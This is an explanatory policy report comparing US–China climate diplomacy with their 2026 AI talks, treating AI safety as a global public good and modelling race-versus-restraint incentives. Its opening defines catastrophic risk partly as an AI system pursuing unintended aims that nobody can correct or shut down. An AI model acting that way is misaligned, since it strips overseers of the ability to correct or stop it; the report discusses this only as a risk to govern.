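# How Catastrophic AI Risk Differs from Climate Change as a Subject of US–China Cooperation

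## What have the United States and China agreed on climate change and on AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a national or global scale. Humans could lose control of an AI system if it pursued aims its developers had not intended and nobody could correct it or shut it down in time. A terrorist group or a criminal could misuse a capable model to design a pathogen or disable a power grid. AI could also cause a military accident if a system misread a radar track and officers acted on the error, or if the automated systems of two rival forces reacted to each other faster than anyone could step in. Damage of this size would cross borders, so no government can protect its people merely by regulating its own companies.

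The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are also the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases and have negotiated over climate change for decades. Some people see those negotiations as a model for talks on AI. On climate, the two governments have issued several joint documents with targets and dates, though the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty. On AI, the two presidents met three times in 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the governments have so far published no joint text. The evidence for the year's best-known AI result, an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, is one American cabinet member's spoken account.

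### Climate agreements since 2014

All United Nations climate talks take place under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments added in 1997, set binding emission targets for developed countries only. China therefore had no target. US senators objected to this, and the United States never ratified the protocol. American and Chinese officials set up a joint working group on climate change in April 2013. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced a target for each country in Beijing.

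| Date | Step | What the parties undertook |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Joint announcement in Beijing | The United States: to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China: to bring its carbon dioxide emissions to a peak around 2030, and to draw about 20% of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by then. |
| December 2015 | Paris Agreement | Nearly 200 parties: to hold warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, to submit national targets every five years, and to report on emissions. The United States and China formally joined on the same day in September 2016. |
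| June 2017 to November 2020 | First US exit | Donald Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017. It took effect on 4 November 2020. |
| February 2021 | US return | Under Joe Biden the United States took on the Paris obligations again. |
| April and November 2021 | Joint statement, then joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference | Both: to write long-term strategies for reaching net zero or carbon neutrality, and to form a working group. China: to draw up a national plan on methane and to reduce coal use in 2026–2030. |
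| November 2023 | Sunnylands statement | Both: to start the working group, to support a tripling of the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and to set 2035 targets that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | Second US exit | Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office. It took effect a year later. |

The working group of 2021 started late because Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022.

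Little of what the two countries have agreed on climate change is binding. The Paris Agreement obliges each party to have a target, renew it and report on progress, but each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A country can give notice of withdrawal three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and it is out a year later. The United States needed no vote in Congress for either of its exits or for its return. The bilateral statements are not treaties, and in them each government mostly declared what it "intends" to do. Still, in the 2014 announcement China accepted an international date for the peak of its emissions for the first time, which made the old division between countries with targets and countries without them hard to defend.

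COP31, the 2026 session of the yearly conference under the 1992 climate convention, opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November. The Reuters article *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the US federal government stayed away for the second year running, while US governors, lawmakers and former officials filled side events and promised a return to the Paris Agreement. By then, Trump had also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention.

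The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, with no overarching agreement. According to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026), conference president Murat Kurum told the closing session that some parties objected to the main text, so the conference did not adopt it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected this "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries. Delegates did adopt several lesser decisions,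 including one on a "just transition" for workers and communities, and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge on electrification.

China's foreign ministry called the result a disappointment but said there was no reason to "lose faith in the multilateral process", according to Carbon Brief's newsletter *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). The failure in Antalya is poor evidence about US–China cooperation, because the decisive dispute set the EU and its allies against other governments over fossil fuels and money, and the US took no official part in it.

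### Beijing and Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

AI entered US–China diplomacy late. Biden administration officials held one meeting on AI with their Chinese counterparts, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing comparable happened under Trump until the Beijing summit of May 2026.

At that summit, the two heads of state held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. American reporting matches this. In July, officials were planning a first session for September but had not settled the dates, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have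 artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The American and Chinese accounts of the Beijing summit did not match on other subjects. According to the White House fact sheet, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. A claim that only one government has published is therefore weak evidence of an agreement, and this also applies to the AI results of the later summits. The specialists consulted after the summit for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, were unsure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

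Trade officials hosted the first AI dialogue in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said it took place within the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the leading figure on the American side. For the climate talks of 2021 to 2023, by contrast, the two presidents appointed special envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, who worked on climate and little else.

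At the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its AI results in its own document. China published a list of eight outcomes, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under the seventh, the governments will establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American document is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI terms are almost the same. Berkowitz's Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), summarises them as a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next meeting by November, and a channel for incidents.

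The two versions differ over the name. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because most researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human, whereas the administration means AI in general. A Chinese official who took the American term in the researchers' sense would expect a much narrower conversation.

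Both governments have thus stated in writing that the dialogue and the channel should exist, but not how the channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for a call, or what each side would tell the other. Neither point had been explained almost two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold, either government can keep silent about an embarrassing failure and still claim to have kept its word.

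Xi went further in the talks than in the list. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's readout, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews.com as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) also contrasts Xi urging safeguards with Trump resisting curbs.

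In Washington, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which is relevant to military accidents but not specific to AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw such working-level steps as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. His comment appears in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

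### Shenzhen: human control of military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the third summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue (Reuters, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That would have moved the talks from general views to technical practice.

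Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. The meeting was nevertheless warm, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

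Accounts differ on what the two countries agreed on AI. Trump said that some guardrails were needed. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails". The two phrases mean different things, and there is no agreed text to settle which is right. In China's account, Thorbecke writes, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had already used that language in September. An early version of the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), opens with the general relationship and an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

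Bessent made the more specific claim in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the understanding broadly, as "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

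The broad and narrow forms would have very different effects. A ship's defences may shoot down an incoming missile with no time for an officer to approve each shot, and a drone may pick its own target within an area that a commander has chosen. The broad form would seem to cover both cases, but both could continue under the narrow form because neither is a major operation. "Involved" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that an officer approves each strike or only that one switched the system on.

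Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese phrase "human control" is compatible with the agreement but does not confirm it, because the phrase states a general principle for AI, while Bessent was describing a rule for armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, for TechRadar, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit. For now, it is best read as a statement of intent that one side has reported and the other has not contradicted.

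It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. The round had not yet taken place on 17 November, two days before the summit. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session, a list of participants or a result, and there is no public sign that the incident channel is in use. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the exchange it had promised. If so, there is still no public sign of the planned comparison of testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

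The two countries have had seven months of AI diplomacy and more than ten years of climate diplomacy, so a direct comparison of the results would be unfair. The climate working group of 2013 was also little more than a forum when it began, and the targets came later. The AI dialogue may be at that stage. But the documents already differ in form. In 2014 the two governments issued a single joint announcement on climate, while on AI each has issued its own, so each can describe the result to its own public as it likes.

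### Coal and oil at the same summits

According to the White House, China agreed in September, as the two presidents were starting to talk about AI, to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The wording that ABC News carried is unclear on whether that amount is for each year or for both together, and coal is not on China's list of eight outcomes. The quantity is small for a country that burns more than four billion tonnes a year, but the agreement shows how far the agenda has moved since 2021, when American envoys were pressing China to use less coal.

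The "oil deal" reported from the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November was a joint declaration in which China, Russia and the United States agreed to "increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products". It gave no quantities or timetable, and analysts doubted that China would act on it soon, as the Carbon Brief newsletter reports, citing Bloomberg. The declaration is hardly a firm commitment, but it is a published text endorsed by three governments, and the summit produced no comparable text on AI.

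### Climate as a model for AI talks

People who use climate change as a model for AI have mostly borrowed its institutions. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, so that policymakers would have an independent account of what AI can do before trying to regulate it. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. China's government also wants the politics of AI handled mainly at the UN. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, replied that the UN should be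 the main channel. Climate diplomacy also combines bilateral talks with talks among all countries.

Another argument is based on the order of events in 2014 and 2015. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, settled their differences first, and a general climate agreement became possible afterwards. On this view, a US–China understanding on AI could make a wider agreement possible.

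The Trump administration rejects the universal part of this. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A government that has left the Paris Agreement twice is also unlikely to want a similar agreement on AI. Others accept the need for US–China talks but prefer a military precedent. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), drew on the history of nuclear weapons but warned that AI differs because private companies lead its development. Observers of the September summit likewise compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

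The choice of precedent depends partly on disputed questions about AI itself. Every country's emissions mix in one atmosphere, whereas companies own AI models and run them on their own or rented machines, and people disagree about whether the risk is shared in the same way. Breaking a climate promise saves a country money, while breaking an AI promise might give it a military lead, and people who expect that lead to be large tend to think it naive to model AI agreements on climate ones. People also disagree about whether Washington and Beijing fear the same thing, whether a rule could stop dangerous uses of a model without stopping profitable ones, and whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run as readily as scientists can estimate a country's emissions. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, which China claims, a complication with no equivalent in climate talks.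 But cooperation on AI may be easier in some ways, because frontier AI involves far fewer governments and companies than fossil fuels do, and an accident could harm the country that caused it within days.

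## Is AI a global commons in the way the atmosphere is?

AI technology is not a global commons. Companies own the models and chips and can turn users away, and the machines are located in particular countries. But everyone would share safety from an AI catastrophe, much as everyone shares a stable climate. Diplomats who call AI a "public good" often don't say whether they mean the technology or the safety, and the two lead to very different negotiations.

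### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it. Bread is both, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is a club good, which is excludable but not rivalrous. The operator can block a receiver, but an extra viewer leaves no less for the others. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because each catch leaves fewer for others and it is hard to keep people from fishing. A public good is neither rivalrous nor excludable. The classic example is the lighthouse, whose light guides every passing ship. It appears in Whiteside's 2009 review of *Why Cooperate?*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett.

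"Global commons" is a legal and political term for a resource or area that no state owns and all can use. Keeping boats out of a high-seas fishery may be technically possible, but international law does not permit it, as Barrett explains in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006). The fishery is therefore a commons partly because governments have left it open, and they can change that. In 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states rights over the fish within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and those fisheries stopped being open to all.

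| Good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish on the high seas | Yes | Not under current law | Common-pool resource |
| The atmosphere as a place to put greenhouse gases | Yes | No | Common-pool resource |
| A stable climate | No | No | Public good |
| Advanced chips and data centres | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| An AI model that its developer keeps on its own servers | Hardly | Yes | Club good |
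| An AI model that anyone can download | No | No | Close to a public good |
| Safety from an AI catastrophe | No | Mostly not | Public good |

The atmosphere appears twice in the table because people use it in two ways. They use it to dispose of carbon dioxide, and they depend on it for a stable climate. For any given limit on warming, the world can emit only so much more carbon dioxide, so each tonne from a Chinese power station leaves less room for American emissions. States control the airspace above their territory, but the gas drifts out of it, and no government can stop another from adding more. The stable climate that results from restraint is a public good, and a government can benefit from it without having cut its own emissions.

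Chips are a private good because a data centre that is busy training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access. Developers can copy a model at almost no cost, so one person's use hardly limits another's as long as there are enough machines to run it. But a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still cut off any customer. Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes a supply chain in private hands, in which companies such as Google and OpenAI build the models, Nvidia and TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the machines. Governments can also restrict access, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips.

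Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Such a model comes close to being a public good because the developer can no longer exclude anyone from using it. But it is open only because its owner chose to release it, a choice countries never had about the atmosphere.

Safety from an AI catastrophe meets both conditions for a public good. If no AI system escapes human control, people in Brazil are safe from that danger without making people in Germany less safe, and no one could limit the benefit to countries that had contributed to it. The description fits a runaway system or an engineered pandemic best. It fits less well for an attack on one country's power grid, which would do most of its harm there, or a military accident between the United States and China, which would hit those two and their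 neighbours first. A government can also partly protect its own people, for instance by hardening its networks or stockpiling vaccines. Still, safety from the largest AI disasters is much more like a stable climate than like a private good such as a data centre.

### How separate efforts add up

Public goods differ in how the efforts of different parties combine. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) describes three patterns, which Anomaly's 2009 review of the book summarises. Some goods depend on the sum of all efforts. Slowing climate change is one of these, so a small country such as Monaco can stay out without making much difference. A weakest-link good depends on the party that contributes least, so the world cannot eradicate polio while any country still has it. A best-shot good needs only one party to succeed, as when one country builds a system to deflect an asteroid.

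Suppose that ten countries emit equal amounts of greenhouse gas and each promises the same cut. If one refuses, 90% of the planned cut remains. The figure may be somewhat lower because heavy industry can move to the country that refused, which Barrett's 2006 chapter calls trade leakage, but the other nine still achieve most of the planned cut.

Now suppose that ten companies develop frontier AI and that each runs an independent risk of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance that all ten avoid it. If each company's risk is 1%, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they allow a comparison:

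| Yearly risk at each of ten developers | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1% at all ten | 9.6% |
| None at nine, 10% at one | 10% |
| 1% at nine, 10% at one | 17.8% |
| None at nine, 1% at one | 1% |

In the second row, nine companies pose no risk, but the total risk is slightly higher than when all ten posed a small risk. The total can never fall below the risk from the least careful developer, whatever the others do.

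This is still not a pure weakest-link good, in which only the worst performer would count, because the care of the other nine lowers the total risk from 17.8% to 10%. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described weakest-link and best-shot games in 1983. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007), a paper on the theory of public goods, treats them as extreme cases, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. Under these assumptions, AI safety is a weaker-link good, but only mildly so, because small independent risks combine almost by simple addition, as emissions do.

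The larger difference from climate is how easily one party can spoil the result. A country that wanted to multiply its emissions by ten would need roughly ten times as many power stations, cars and factories. A developer could multiply the risk it poses by ten without growing, just by skipping tests or ignoring warnings, and it would save money. The size of a country's economy is a good guide to the harm it can do to the climate, but a company's size is a much weaker guide to the harm it can do with AI once it can build a frontier model.

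The example also assumes that the companies fail independently. If all ten trained their models in the same flawed way, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster could be much closer to 1% than to 9.6%. But misuse may be better described as a pure weakest-link problem, because a terrorist refused by nine models can turn to the tenth. Barrett similarly classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage, since none can count on the others' vigilance.

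AI safety is also partly a best-shot public good. Private donations in the United States paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world has used them. Similarly, one laboratory might find a reliable way to control advanced AI and publish it. But a method protects people only where developers adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that careless developers are at least as much of a problem as missing discoveries.

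### Who has a reason to contribute?

Weakest-link goods should suffer less from free-riding than other public goods. A country that cuts its emissions too little can rely on the cuts of others, but a party that neglects a weakest-link good lowers the level for everyone, itself included. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play such games and found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as the theory predicted.

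AI developers may behave worse than those players because they also compete with one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the industry. But it predicts that developers will take much less care than is efficient, since a careless company gains an edge while its competitors suffer most of the harm. The experiments therefore give little reason for optimism about AI, especially if carelessness could also give a country a military lead.

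With a weakest-link good, the stronger parties also have a reason to help the weaker ones. The standard example is the campaign against smallpox. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but still had to vaccinate against it. Barrett reports that the campaign received about $100 million in outside assistance over roughly ten years, while eradication was worth an estimated $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $150 million to the United States. By the same logic, an American company with a good safety technique should want its Chinese competitors to use it, and vice versa. It is less clear whether either could share a technique without also strengthening a rival.

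### The 2025 paper on AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) is the most thorough study of the question. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Oxford University, Concordia AI (a Beijing social enterprise concerned with AI safety) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (an American think tank). Scholars from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities also took part.

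They conclude that AI safety can reasonably count as a global public good, although many of the inputs it needs cannot. Compute, research money and specialised staff are rivalrous and excludable, but the knowledge that safety research produces usually spreads, and the protection it gives extends beyond the country that paid for it. Companies tend to invest too little in safety because they pay for it but receive only part of the benefit. They also find that each of the three ways contributions can combine applies to some part of the work. Common standards for assessing models need many contributors, basic monitoring has to reach every place where developers operate, and a breakthrough in proving that a system is safe needs to happen only once.

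Blomquist and colleagues are cautious about what follows. They recommend no particular policy and end with a list of research questions. They also see three main weaknesses in the public-good frame:

- It can blur responsibility. If safety is everyone's task, the few companies and governments that could do most about it have an excuse to wait for the rest.
- Safety work often makes AI more capable. A better understanding of what happens inside a model helps the people who supervise it, but may also help someone build a more powerful one. The authors call this the "safety-capability paradox".
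- Safety rules may hold back poorer countries. Developing countries had a similar worry about limits on emissions, and the 1992 climate convention answered it with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

Blurred responsibility is a smaller problem in talks between Washington and Beijing than at the UN, because these two governments have the most power over frontier developers. The link between safety and capability is a bigger problem, because the two countries are rivals. However, the paper names measures that governments could share without revealing much, such as testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is one such measure.

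The paper also borrows the economist Mancur Olson's observation that some parties gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. A great power might therefore impose safety rules on its own companies out of self-interest and protect other countries in the process. But by the arithmetic above, even if the United States made every American developer perfectly safe, Americans would still face all the risk from Chinese developers, and the same holds for China.

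### What Beijing and Washington say

Chinese officials have called AI a public good since at least July 2025, but they have changed what the phrase refers to. On 26 July, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should become an international public good that benefits all humanity, according to China's international state broadcaster, CGTN (2025). The conference issued an action plan the same day. One English version, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Another, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says only that AI "can also be" one.

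At the next conference, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping used the phrase for things that China supplies. He said that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, as well as an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. By November, Xiong (2026) was calling WAICO itself "a public good for improving global AI governance" in a Xinhua article, *Riding the wave of innovation*.

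Few of these are public goods in the economist's sense. A training place taken by one official is unavailable to another, and a warning system for 30 chosen countries is closer to a club good. In Chinese diplomacy, "public good" mostly means something useful that a responsible power offers to others. In the same address, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not call safety a public good.

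Chinese scholars have described AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues cite a Chinese report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released at the Shanghai conference in July 2024. They also cite a statement from a meeting in Venice that September, where Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good.

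Trump's rejection of global AI regulation in November repeated a position his administration had already taken. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he said there (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*), in a speech that AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) dates to 20 February. He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also compared AI risk with climate change, warning that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucracy and central control.

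Kratsios's argument for local rules is reasonable where the effects of AI stay local, as with software for schools or hospitals. It does not address disasters that cross borders, which he largely set aside as "speculative". The administration's opposition to global institutions also does not rule out every international text, or a bargain with China. The United States and China both signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and seven months later Washington agreed to a dialogue on AI with Beijing.

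### The dispute over access

Calling AI a commons can hide a dispute over who gets to use it. Every country already has access to the atmosphere, and climate negotiators argue about how much each may emit. Most countries have too little AI technology and want more.

Much of the Chinese language about sharing AI concerns access to the technology. In his July speech, Xi warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI and against "overstretching the national security concept", probably a reference to American export controls. Leaders at the conference said that AI technologies should be "shared and governed by all countries", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The subject came up again around the APEC summit in Shenzhen, when *APEC领导人如何看待AI产业发展？* (2026), an article on the APEC leaders' views in the Chinese business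 magazine Caixin, stressed that cooperation should not be limited to the most advanced countries and companies.

The United States has its own programme to export American chips, models and data centres, with loans for poorer buyers. Kratsios promoted it in New Delhi and described it as a way for countries to own and control their AI. Both powers are therefore courting the same governments. Chatham House finds that many countries in the Global South prioritise access to AI over regulating it.

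The objection is right about the technology. Calling privately owned chips and models a commons amounts to proposing that their owners share them, and the United States will not accept that as a mere description. The objection is weaker against the claim that safety is a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the concept of a public good to cover causes such as a ban on therapeutic cloning, and argues that it works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Avoiding an AI catastrophe meets that standard, but giving every country the most capable models does not, because many people would consider it dangerous.

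The two aims can even conflict. If wider access raised the number of frontier developers from ten to twenty, and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would rise from 9.6% to about 18%. Sharing training courses and weather warnings doesn't raise that risk, so governments can share a great deal of AI safely. The aims conflict over the most advanced chips and models, which are also what China most wants from the United States.

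Environmental negotiators have had an easier way to settle such disputes. When governments amended the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1990, rich countries agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, as Barrett describes. That money did not harm the ozone layer, but if China asked for advanced chips in return for cooperating on AI safety, supplying them would increase the capabilities that worry the US government.

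## Does a country gain more by breaking an AI agreement than a climate agreement?

A country probably has more to gain by breaking an AI agreement. Cheating on a climate agreement only saves money, whereas cheating on an AI agreement might bring so much military power that the other country could not retaliate. But the forbidden AI system could also cause a catastrophe that harms the country that built it. If that is likely enough, even a selfish government does better to keep the agreement, provided it trusts its rival to do the same.

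Two small games illustrate the difference by showing how the incentives fit together. Their numbers are invented and are not estimates of how large the real incentives are.

### A climate game

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to cut emissions. A country that cuts loses 3, and its cut gives each country 2 because they share an atmosphere. If both cut, each gains 2 + 2 and loses 3, for a net payoff of 1. If only one cuts, it gains 2 and loses 3, for a net payoff of −1, while the other gains 2 and loses nothing. The table gives country A's payoff first and country B's second.

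| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 2 by not cutting and only 1 by cutting. If B does not cut, A gets 0 by not cutting and −1 by cutting. A therefore does better by not cutting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because a cut gives the two countries a combined benefit of 4, but the country that makes it gives up 3 and gets only 2 of that benefit.

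The stakes of a single breach of a climate agreement are small. The country that cheats goes from 1 to 2, while the other drops from 1 to −1 but can get back to 0 by ending its own cuts. If the game is repeated, the threat of ending cuts can deter cheating. Suppose each country cuts emissions for as long as the other does and stops for good after the first breach. A country that cheats then gets 2 once and 0 in every later round, while countries that both keep the agreement get 1 in every round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Climate diplomacy has many rounds, with new targets every five years and a conference every year.

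### An AI game

Now suppose that the two countries agree not to build AI beyond a certain level of capability. If both hold back, each gets C, the value of the AI that the agreement still allows. A country that races alone gets V if it succeeds. With probability p it causes a catastrophe instead, which costs it L. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, and it pays when this is more than C. Rearranged, the condition is:

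p < (V − C) / (V + L)

With V = 100, C = 60 and L = 100, the threshold is 40/200, or 20%, so a government gains by cheating only if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 20%. If L, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000 instead, the threshold falls to 40/1,100, or about 3.6%. A better agreement also lowers the threshold, to 10% if C is 80 and L is still 100.

A larger prize raises the risk that leaders would accept. If they valued winning at 1,000 and a catastrophe at −1,000, they would accept a risk of up to 47%. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

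The formula assumes that the rival holds back. Suppose instead that the rival races. Assume that the loser gets 0, that each country is equally likely to win if both race, and that both countries lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Assume for now that a second racer does not change the risk.

| What the country does | Average payoff if p = 10% | Average payoff if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
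| Holds back, and so does its rival | 60 | 60 |
| Races while its rival holds back | 80 | 40 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 35 | 5 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −10 | −30 |

At a risk of 10%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as they were over emissions. At 30%, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because its payoff is 60 instead of 40. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because its payoff is 5 instead of −30. This is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. Neither country gains by exploiting the other's restraint, but both may still race out of fear. With these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will.

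A country whose rival is already racing may do better to stay out, because joining could make the rival hurry and raise the risk of catastrophe. In the 30% case, the second country should still join unless doing so would push the risk above 53%. But if a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 and a single racer poses a 5% risk, the second country should stay out when joining would push the risk above about 9.5%. Holding back would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so the fear of being left behind would no longer justify racing.

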